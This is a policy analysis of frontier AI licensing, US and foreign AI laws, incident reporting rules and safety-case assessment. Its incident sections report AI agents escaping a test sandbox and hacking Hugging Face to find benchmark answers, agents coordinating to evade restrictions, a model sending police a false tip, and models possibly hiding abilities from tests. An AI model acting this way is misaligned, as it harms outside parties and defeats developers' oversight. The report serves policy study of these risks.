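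Aviation also shows how a modified product can win approval without enough scrutiny. Boeing obtained approval for the 737 MAX as an amendment to a 1960s certificate. New software could push the aircraft's nose down because of a single faulty sensor, and the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees, did not grasp the danger. Two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, killed 346 people. An AI regulator would also have to decide, many times a year, whether a retrained model that its developer called a minor update needed a new approval.

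Nuclear licensing is the nearest parallel to a licence to train an AI model. A reactor can be dangerous before it sells any electricity, so its owner has traditionally needed one permit to build and another to operate. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations inspectors at operating plants, and operators need its approval for any change that would raise the risk of an accident more than minimally. Mark and Scher would apply the nuclear industry's emphasis on containment to AI, for instance by keeping dangerous models off networks and preventing theft of the weights. Data centres are as conspicuous as reactors. But physicists could calculate how a reactor core would behave before anyone built it, while officials have no comparable theory for predicting which abilities a training run will produce.

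### What licensing would gain and cost

The case for requiring permission in advance is strongest when the harm can't be undone. A court can order a company to withdraw a chatbot, but not to retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. Mark and Scher point out that governments tend to act after disasters, as when the United States created the FAA after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956. But waiting for permission also delays a model's benefits. Suppose a new model would bring $100 billion a year more in benefits than the models it replaces. A 90-day review would then cost about $25 billion, and would be worth it only if it lowered the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster by at least 2.5 percentage points. A 30-day review would have to lower that chance by about 0.8 points. This favours short reviews, with full reviews only for models that add a new danger.

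Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. A licence gives them a reason to share what they know, because they cannot sell without providing evidence. The Boeing case is a fair objection, since an agency that relies on the applicant's account learns only what the applicant chooses to tell it. Direct access to weights and training data, as in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, would help more than a longer application. A testing rule can require that access without giving officials a veto.

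Competition is another argument for licensing, because a company that delays a model for extra tests may lose customers to one that does not, whereas a licence delays both. Voluntary promises have been a weak substitute. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), charges that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. But an American licence does not bind Chinese developers, and RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, warned that limits on release could help them win foreign markets. Sanders answers that Reagan negotiated with Gorbachev, and the bill would direct the government to seek an international ban. Until such a ban exists, the objection has force against long pauses but rather less against a review of a few weeks.

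Critics of licensing worry most about who would end up controlling it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, that is 0.1% of revenue for a company earning $20 billion and 40% for one earning $50 million. Established companies may therefore welcome a rule that keeps others out. Altman proposed licences when OpenAI already led the market, and several of Anderljung's co-authors worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind. These interests are a reason to look closely at the details of the proposal, though they don't make it wrong. A high threshold, for example, would exempt most small companies. Capture can also happen without licensing. Just Security's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* argues that the administration's voluntary review scheme of June 2026 already favours insiders, because developers and officials together choose, without stated criteria, the "trusted partners" who get early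 access.

ITIF (2026), a technology think tank, objects to the Sanders-Casar ban, arguing that better AI could speed up medicine and lower costs for families. People who warn that licensing can stall an industry usually point to nuclear power. In 2012 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978. High building costs and weak demand explain part of that gap, and aviation grew enormously under strict certification. Licensing therefore need not stop an industry, but it can when approval takes longer than investors will wait.

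The licensor may also abuse its power. A company that needs approval to earn revenue will find it hard to refuse an official's other requests, and the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, fears that officials would eventually make demands about what models may say. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* describes a hypothetical president who gives early access to one party's national committee before an election and denies it to the other's. It proposes mandatory disclosure of any restriction, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn it. The danger exists even without a licensing law, since the administration used existing export controls in June to take two Anthropic models off the market. A statute with published criteria would probably leave officials less discretion than they have now.

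A last group of critics would regulate the uses of AI and leave its development alone. Colorado moved this way in May 2026, when it replaced its broad AI law with narrower duties such as disclosure and human review of important decisions, according to AI Central's *Free to Build*. The fullest theoretical case is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to reorganise the work around it. They argue that society therefore has time to adapt and should invest in resilience, such as better defences against hacking. They group licensing with other attempts to stop the spread of AI, and expect such attempts to fail as training gets cheaper. In the meantime, they argue, licensing would leave everyone dependent on a few companies whose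 mistakes would affect all their customers at once.

Slow adoption by businesses is a good reason to doubt forecasts of sudden economic upheaval. It is less reassuring about attackers, who don't need an organisation's approval, or about agents inside a developer's own data centre. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, cites an episode in July 2026 in which more than 1,000 agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and co-ordinated to get round restrictions. The company took nearly two weeks to notice. Rules on software used for hiring or lending would not have applied, nor would a licence required only for public release.

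### Free speech and executive power

An American licence would have to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect training algorithms, which engineers write and discuss in readable code, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. They think a model's output is probably protected as its user's speech. The Supreme Court has not ruled on any of these points.

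If the First Amendment does apply, a licence is a prior restraint, a rule that stops speech before it happens. Courts accept such restraints when the law sets clear standards, requires prompt decisions, allows judicial review and makes the government justify a refusal. The last condition conflicts with the FDA model, in which the company must prove its product safe. Judges would not require these safeguards if they regarded the licence as content-neutral. But a test of whether a model explains how to make a pathogen depends on what the text says, so a court might demand that the rule be narrowly tailored to a compelling interest.

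Mark and Scher find some encouragement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups, even in peaceful conflict resolution, without requiring proof of an imminent attack. They consider an outright ban on AI development riskier in court than a licence. Secrecy rules for AI research would be even harder to defend, because the government would have to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

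The other constitutional limit concerns the president. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress before it decides matters of great economic and political importance. Just Security's article concludes that courts would quickly block a licensing system created by executive order. Trump's order of 2 June 2026 expressly states that it does not create one, but it does set up the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need, according to NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Even with a statute, writing federal rules often takes more than a year. Mark and Scher consider this delay a bigger obstacle to licensing than free speech. Congress could reduce it by writing deadlines and emergency procedures into the law.

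### Signs of a licence gone wrong

The number of refusals is a poor guide to whether a licence has become a formality. The FDA approves most applications for new drugs, but only about one in ten drugs that enter human trials is approved, because companies abandon most of the others. A better sign is whether developers have delayed, changed or dropped models because of the review. If none have after several years, and approvals take equally long whether the test results are good or bad, the licence is probably a formality. Other warning signs are that applicants write their own tests, or that the agency neither suspends nor re-examines a licence after a serious incident.

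The agency creates a barrier to entry if newcomers wait longer than established companies for approval of models of similar ability, or have to meet conditions unrelated to any danger, such as a minimum company size. Secret criteria have the same effect, since a company with contacts at the agency can ask what they are. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), published in June, criticizes the informal American system because nobody, including the administration, knew what approval required. The government still had not published its framework in October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

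A licence can fail in both ways at once through its treatment of updates. If established developers can get each new model approved as an amendment to an old approval, as Boeing did with the 737 MAX, while every newcomer faces a full review, the licence restrains only the newcomers.

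## What current and proposed laws require of developers

The American and European laws in force require developers of frontier models to plan for severe risks, publish at least part of the plan and report serious incidents. None requires them to get permission before releasing a model. China requires approval before a public launch, although its officials mostly check the content of the model's output.

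### Europe, China and three American states

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every developer must document its model, inform the businesses that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. If the model poses systemic risk, the developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks it finds, protect the weights and report serious incidents. Companies that sign the Code of Practice agree to write a safety framework and to send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model that poses systemic risk. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, so it has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way.

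The Commission has had the power to fine these developers only since 2 August 2026, and developers of models already on sale before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The EU's recent amendments, known as the digital omnibus, mostly concern other parts of the Act. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules on high-risk uses, such as hiring software, from August 2026 to December 2027, but they left the dates for the duties on general-purpose models unchanged.

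China's Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public, but not models that a company only tests or uses internally. If a service could influence public opinion, its provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration before launch. Under a 2024 technical standard, providers check at least 1,000 answers by hand, on subjects from subversion to discrimination, and at least 90% must be acceptable. A provider that finds its model producing illegal content must stop the output, retrain the model and tell the authorities. The regulator reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products in the first phase of a 2025 enforcement campaign.

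California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* lists ten subjects that a large developer's published framework must cover, including its risk thresholds, the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using its models internally. The developer must then follow the framework. This favors vague frameworks over precise ones, because a vague commitment is harder to break. In February 2026 a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had complied.

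New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same pattern, with some additions. Both require large developers to keep information about their ownership on file with the state, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois was the first state to require outside safety audits, according to KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026). CSIS found that legislators in New York and California removed outside evaluation from earlier versions of their bills.

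| Law | Status | Deadline for reporting incidents | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the Code, by severity | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
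| RAISE Act (New York) | In force from January 2027 | 72 hours | $1 million, or $3 million for later violations |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | Enacted in 2026 | 72 hours | $3 million for later violations |
| Interim Measures (China) | In force since August 2023 | Promptly, for illegal content | Suspension of the service, and fines under other laws |
| FRONTIER Act | Proposed | 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation per day, or $10 million for defying an emergency order |
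| AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed | 15 days | $2 million per day, or $20 million for defying an order |

A company with an annual turnover of $20 billion could be fined up to $600 million under the European law, but only $1 million under California's SB 53, or about 26 minutes of its revenue. A company that expects to pay only the fine has little financial reason to obey SB 53, though a public lawsuit by the state's attorney general could drive customers away.

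### Reports, audits and verifiers under the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including the Democrat Lori Trahan, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The bill would write many of the state laws' requirements into federal law and create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to oversee them. It would sort developers into three tiers by size, with more duties for larger developers.

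With each new or substantially changed model, every frontier developer would have to publish a report covering the model's intended uses, its restrictions and any assessments of catastrophic risk. The developer could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to send the Under Secretary the full text. It would also have to report critical safety incidents.

Large developers would have to register, publish a safety framework and follow it. Once a year, they would pay an outside auditor to check that they were following the framework. The auditor could not have a financial interest in the company, and its fee could not depend on the result. Every three months, developers would send the Under Secretary a summary of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of frontier models.

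Each of the very large developers would also have to hire a licensed independent verifier to judge whether its precautions were adequate under the bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk. An audit of this kind would not assess their adequacy. The verifier would report at least every six months to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so the company could not ask for changes before officials saw the findings. The company would then have 14 days to explain how it would correct any failings, and the verifier would have seven days to judge whether the proposed corrections were enough. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

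The text from the U.S. House of Representatives would penalise a company that fails to answer the verifier, but it sets no explicit penalty for answering on time and rejecting the advice. The Under Secretary could close this gap by making some corrections mandatory. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored the verifier's warning. Victims of a catastrophe could sue the verifier only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury.

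The system would take years to start working. If the bill became law on 1 July 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late December to write the licensing rules. If the first verifier got its licence six months later, in June 2028, the largest developers would have until June 2029 to hire one, and the first report might not arrive until the end of 2029.

### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", whether its developer was training it, selling it or using it internally. The Secretary would start with a provisional order, based on a preliminary determination. The developer would first get notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent.

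A provisional order would last at most 45 days. The developer would have 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary would then have 30 days to hold it and decide. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show that "adequate evidence" supported the order. Unless a final order followed, the provisional order would lapse seven days after the decision, so a developer that asked for a hearing on the first day could be free of the order after about 37 days.

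A final order would need a written finding stating the facts and reasons. It would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer could challenge the order in the federal district court in Washington and then in the D.C. Circuit, but it would stay in force unless a court suspended it. Anyone who wilfully defied an order could face up to 10 years in prison.

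The burden of proof gives developers only limited protection. It applies only at the Secretary's hearing, which an official chosen by the Secretary may conduct. In court, the developer would have to show that the final order was arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. No court could review a provisional order before there was a final one, except on constitutional grounds. A company that earned $100 million a day from a model could therefore lose $4.5 billion before a judge considered whether the danger was real. The argument for this delay is that a model helping with a cyberattack should not keep running during litigation. Congress could address both concerns by letting a judge review a provisional order within a week or two while the order remained in force.

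The bill would also restrain the government by making emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A developer could ask a court to set aside an export control directive like the one used against Anthropic in June 2026 if the directive rested in substantial part on fear of imminent catastrophe. An administration could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason, such as the risk of ordinary espionage.

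### A kill switch at Homeland Security

On the same day, the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced a rival bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). It covers companies that earn at least $500 million a year from AI systems whose training computation would cost over $100 million at cloud prices. These companies would have to be able to cut off users, stop a model from answering and shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to do so after a "covered incident". Anadolu's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains that the company would carry out the order, so officials would not hold a switch themselves.

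The two bills would let the government intervene at different points. The Secretary of Commerce could act before any harm had happened if the Secretary identified a risk of mass casualties or of a billion dollars in damage. Homeland Security would have to wait for an incident, though the incident need not cause harm. A model hiding its actions from a monitor or sabotaging an instruction to shut down would be enough. A company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, and if it got no answer within five days, the request would count as refused. It could also go straight to the D.C. Circuit.

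If Congress passed both bills as they stand, they would conflict. The FRONTIER Act would bar the federal government from using any other law to restrict a model over an imminent catastrophic risk unless that law expressly mentioned the FRONTIER Act's emergency section, which the Kill Switch Act doesn't do.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), doubts that the government could act quickly enough to stop a cyber intrusion. He also expects companies to do the minimum the law requires and stop competing on safety. His first objection is strong for an attack that is over in hours, but weaker for agents that stay active for days without their developer noticing. Reason also reports concerns that the bill is a "knee-jerk reaction" to OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in. The bill's text is dated 13 July, eight days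 before that disclosure, so its sponsors drafted it without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible. A shutdown order also could not reach copies of an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased model on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skill, with some of their usual refusals switched off. The agents got out of the isolated test environment and onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face's servers to look for the answers to the test. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI traced it to its own testing, KQED reported.

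OpenAI did not have to report the hack to California under SB 53, according to Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the office that receives the reports. He told a state hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". The law counts a loss of control over a model, or the theft of its weights, as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The hack fits this last category most closely. ExploitGym tests hacking rather than deception, so one could argue that the exception for tests did not apply. The Institute for Law & AI considers it "far from clear" whether the break-in was reportable under the California, New York and Illinois laws.

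New York's legislature had passed a broader definition in June 2025. It included a model acting without a user's request, if this was evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. That wording would probably have covered the break-in, but the governor's later amendments brought the Act closer to California's law.

The FRONTIER Act drops the requirement of death or injury, so OpenAI would have had to report a loss of control to the Under Secretary within 72 hours of having good reason to believe that one had occurred. But the bill does not define "loss of control", and experts disagree about whether this incident was one. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, quoted in Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, objects to the term because the models were pursuing a task they had been given, with a faulty reward. A developer could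 use this argument to avoid reporting. Congress could prevent that by listing specific events, such as a model leaving its test environment or entering somebody else's computers without permission. The bill would also let Hugging Face file a report itself, although the Under Secretary would not have to read it.

The Kill Switch Act excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI could argue that the models were being tested throughout, and the government could answer that the test ended when the models left the controlled environment. Excluding only what stays inside that environment would be simpler.

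The European Code seems to fit the case best. It gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model and expressly includes cyberattacks. China's Interim Measures would not apply, because OpenAI was using the models internally.

California eventually turned to older law when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November for creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Bonta called the attack "only one of 80 known incidents". OpenAI answered that the suit singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found. The case might establish what care a developer owes to outsiders during testing, but a lawsuit filed four months later cannot replace a prompt warning.

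### The false tip in Philadelphia

The same month, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The site marked the tip as spam. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in a review of unintended actions its models had taken during evaluations and internal use. The police called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

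Haiku is Anthropic's smallest model and was most likely trained with far less compute than the American laws and bills require for a frontier model. If so, the reporting duties in the three state laws and the FRONTIER Act would not apply to it. If a larger model had sent the same false tip, SB 53 would still not require Anthropic to report it, because the tip injured nobody and deceived the police rather than the developer. The FRONTIER Act, however, might require Anthropic to report it as a loss of control.

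| Text | Hugging Face break-in | Philadelphia tip |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | No, according to the state official | No |
| RAISE Act and SB 315, once in force | Unclear; 72 hours if covered | No |
| FRONTIER Act | Probably, to the Under Secretary within 72 hours | Probably not |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Doubtful; to Homeland Security within 15 days if covered | Probably not |
| EU Code | Probably, to the AI Office within 5 days | Probably not |
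| China's Interim Measures | No | No |

A shorter reporting deadline would have done little to reduce the delay in Philadelphia. All the American deadlines start when the developer learns of the incident, so a company that does not check what its agents have done can take two months to notice and still report on time. These laws also generally do not require the developer to tell the people its model has affected, so a report to California or federal officials would have been of little use to a detective with a false lead.

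OpenAI has asked California for a change that would address part of this. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it proposed in August that SB 53 require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. That description closely fits the Hugging Face attack but excludes the Philadelphia tip, which arrived through a form open to anyone. A better rule for small incidents would require developers to review their agents' activity on outside websites within a few days and notify the owner of any affected site. Officials would then need reports only on serious cases.

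### Who should make the rules

The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as targets. The June discussion draft would have covered any state law specifically regulating how developers build models, but it would have expired after three years. The July bill is narrower and has no end date.

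If a court reads "new" to mean duties that did not exist when the federal law took effect, California could keep enforcing SB 53, which is the opposite of what the sponsors intend. Bonta's lawsuit could probably continue either way, because it relies on laws that apply to every business, and the bill does not affect those laws.

Supporters of one national rule argue that a developer trains a model once and offers it in every state, so the strictest state in effect decides for the whole country. Representative Erin Houchin, who supports the June draft, warned of falling behind China because of "a patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*. Federal officials also have classified intelligence about weapons and cyberattacks that a state emergency office lacks. However, complying with the laws in California,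 New York and Illinois is less of a burden than "patchwork" suggests, because they have nearly the same structure. A company that meets the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois will also meet California's usual 15-day deadline.

Opponents of overriding state AI laws point to Congress's record. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill, but Congress has still not passed a frontier safety law. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation calls state lawmakers a "backstop" for times when Congress stalls. CSIS adds that the states have served as test beds, since the most burdensome proposals failed and more moderate ones became law. Illinois, for example, could show whether mandatory audits find problems before Congress requires them nationwide. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026)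 reports that trade groups such as the Business Software Alliance supported the June draft, while the AFL-CIO and Public Citizen were among those who criticized its limits on state law.

The order in which the parts of a federal law take effect may matter more than whether state or federal regulation is better in principle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) warned that the June draft could remove state law before the federal testing methods and assessors existed. The July bill has the same problem. Its limits on the states would take effect on enactment, but the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set up a channel for incident reports, and developers would have a year to publish their frameworks. In the meantime, a developer might not have to report incidents to anyone. Congress could avoid this by keeping each state duty in force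 until its federal replacement is operating.

### The bill in the next Congress

Obernolte had hoped for a committee hearing in November and a full House vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Any bill that has not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Trahan has been rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes, according to a Politico report that Lau and colleagues summarise. The new version would override only state laws that are less strict than the federal one. It would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement.

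A federal minimum of this kind would let states experiment without weakening protection elsewhere, but courts would have to decide what "less strict" means. A state law that required reports within 24 hours, but only of fatal incidents, would be stricter than the federal bill on timing and more lenient on coverage. Comparing the laws duty by duty would be easier than ranking them as a whole. Companies would also lose much of what they wanted from a national law, because any state could still require more.

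Democrats will control both chambers from January, but most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. With 56 Senate seats, the party would need four Republican votes, and President Trump could still veto the bill. The Associated Press reported on 4 December that lawmakers still disagreed about whether to override state law. Trump's administration wants Congress to override state AI laws it considers burdensome, so he would have little reason to sign a bill that left the strictest ones in force.

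## Who judges whether a system is reliable

Whatever Congress does with the FRONTIER Act, somebody will have to judge whether developers' precautions work. For now, developers mostly do this themselves. They have begun to invite outsiders to check their conclusions, but the companies decide what these reviewers see and often what they may publish.

### Four candidates

| Assessor | Access | Expertise | Independence | Power after a bad finding |
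|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Everything, including training | Greatest on its own models | None | Can retrain, delay or withdraw the model |
| Outside auditor or evaluator | Whatever the developer grants | High, but few people have it | Depends on who chooses, pays and admits it | Can publish, if the developer agrees |
| Government institute | Models before release, by agreement | High, with secret intelligence on weapons | Has no product to sell, but answers to politicians | Can advise and warn |
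| Standards body | Usually documents rather than models | Largely borrowed from industry | Depends on who sits on the committee | Certifiers can refuse a certificate |

A developer knows its models best and can act fastest on a bad result, but it also writes the rules it has to follow. Anthropic's safety policy gives its chief executive and board a veto over large advances, yet the company can change the policy at any time, according to thezvi in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists two thresholds that the company had changed since its previous report, one for automated AI research and one for biological and chemical weapons.

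Anthropic has filters that stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. In the August report, it also admits that these filters did not run on 133 million chats with contractors over about eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. An outsider who couldn't see the company's internal traffic would not have found this, so the public learned of it only because Anthropic disclosed it.

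The best-known outside evaluator is METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit in Berkeley, California. Donors fund it, and it accepts no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them for research, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR could therefore survive financially without a company's goodwill, but it would have much less to evaluate.

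Bringing in an outside specialist does not guarantee careful work. Claude models attacked real organisations during four cybersecurity tests, all built by the outside firm Irregular, according to SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’*. The test environments had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told they did not. In January 2026 an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally broke the machine it was meant to attack, tried eight times to quit the exercise, and then broke into a stranger's computer. METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents.

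Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta before release but cannot approve or ban them, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*. In August, AISI reported an accident in which agents in one of its own cyber tests had acted against real people. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened internet access and added live monitoring, and could resume most of its work by the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

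The American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. In June 2026 OpenAI proposed that CAISI evaluate every frontier model before release. The Institute for Security and Technology points out two weaknesses in the proposal. First, CAISI could not block a release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the requirement would depend on the agency having enough staff to finish on time. Second, CAISI would develop its methods with the companies whose models it was evaluating. Anthropic's proposal of the same month would let the government block or reverse a release.

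The Institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government assessment could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. That is plausible for technical work, but an assessor independent of the companies may still be subject to political pressure. The present administration is fighting Anthropic in court, and an institute that answers to it would have trouble convincing people that it judged Anthropic and its rivals by the same standard.

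Standards bodies, such as the International Organization for Standardization, write the criteria that other people apply. Its standard ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages AI. A certificate means that the company has suitable procedures, but gives a buyer little evidence of how a particular model behaves. Standards committees are also slow. European committees missed their original 2025 deadline for standards under the AI Act.

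Shared testing methods would still be valuable. Anthropic has warned that results can change with details such as whether a question is multiple-choice, Ryan reports in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*. OpenAI and Anthropic have complained that AISI and CAISI use different tests, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. If two institutes use different tests and disagree about a model, nobody can tell whether one made a mistake or they measured different things.

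### The safety case

Many safety engineers think the assessor should examine a safety case, which is "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The company usually writes the case, since it knows the system. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller ones, and explains why the evidence supports each. A regulator then checks the argument for flaws. A safety case suits a new technology better than a checklist does, because the company can use whatever evidence is relevant.

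Anthropic's Risk Report makes eight main claims about misalignment, in which models pursue aims their developer did not intend. Three of them are that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they could hide, that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment, and that safeguards would be somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe even if it had.

A safety argument with several layers can be strong because every layer must fail before disaster follows. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has hidden harmful aims, a 5% chance that it can act on them unnoticed, and a 20% chance that the safeguards fail. If these are independent, the chance of all three is 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 1 in 2,000. But the low figures for aims and abilities depend on tests. If the model recognised the tests and hid both, and the true figures were 30% each, the chance of all three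 would be 1.8%, which is 36 times as high.

Anthropic lists this weakness among the limits of its argument, acknowledging that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety group, argues that many of the current tests share the same flaws, so combining them adds little assurance. A reviewer should therefore ask whether each claim has evidence and what single error could undermine several claims at once.

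The choice of hazards matters as much as the argument, because a case can be sound about the dangers it covers and leave out the one that occurs. Anthropic chose which ways misalignment might cause a catastrophe to consider in its report, and the report's seventh claim is that this choice was good enough. The EU's Code of Practice leaves less to the developer by naming four risks that every signatory must assess. A regulator could go further by publishing a minimum list, requiring developers to add to it, and letting outside experts propose hazards that the developer must either address or give reasons for excluding. How much of the remaining risk to accept is a separate decision.

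Feakins and colleagues object more broadly that AI developers tend to build a model first and then argue that it is safe because their tests found nothing wrong. In aviation, engineers identify hazards before they design an engine, and the case for its safety rests mainly on the design decisions that follow. The researchers also criticise an AI safety case that offers evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattacks, but no argument connecting the two. A reader of that case would not learn why the tests should have caught the danger. They call a safety case that merely confirms a decision already taken "paper safety".

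The comparison with aviation has limits, since nobody designs a model's individual abilities the way engineers design a turbine blade. But developers do choose the training data and decide what to reward. If a company had removed detailed virology from the training data, for example, its case for biological safety could rest on that decision as well as on test results. A safety case begun before training could include such decisions, and a reviewer could challenge them while they were still easy to change.

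### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR examined Anthropic's safety arguments several times in 2026. In March, METR (2026) agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 posed a very low but not negligible risk of catastrophe through misaligned actions. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already used the model for weeks without a major incident. No such evidence exists before a model is released. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated AI research, partly because it relied on a small survey with coarse questions.

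By August, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment from very low to low. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published by METR on 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low. They attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring looked weaker than the public evidence suggested.

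An outsider can conclude from this that three informed people found the low rating plausible for the models of July 2026. The review gives little reason to think that the next models will be safe, because limited capability no longer protects against harm once models become more capable. The review was also light, based only on Anthropic's internal report. Jurkovic and colleagues could judge whether the conclusion followed from the evidence presented, but not whether Anthropic had gathered that evidence well.

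Anthropic had the right to veto the review and to redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. A veto can still distort the public record, because readers who see several mild reviews do not know whether a harsh one went unpublished.

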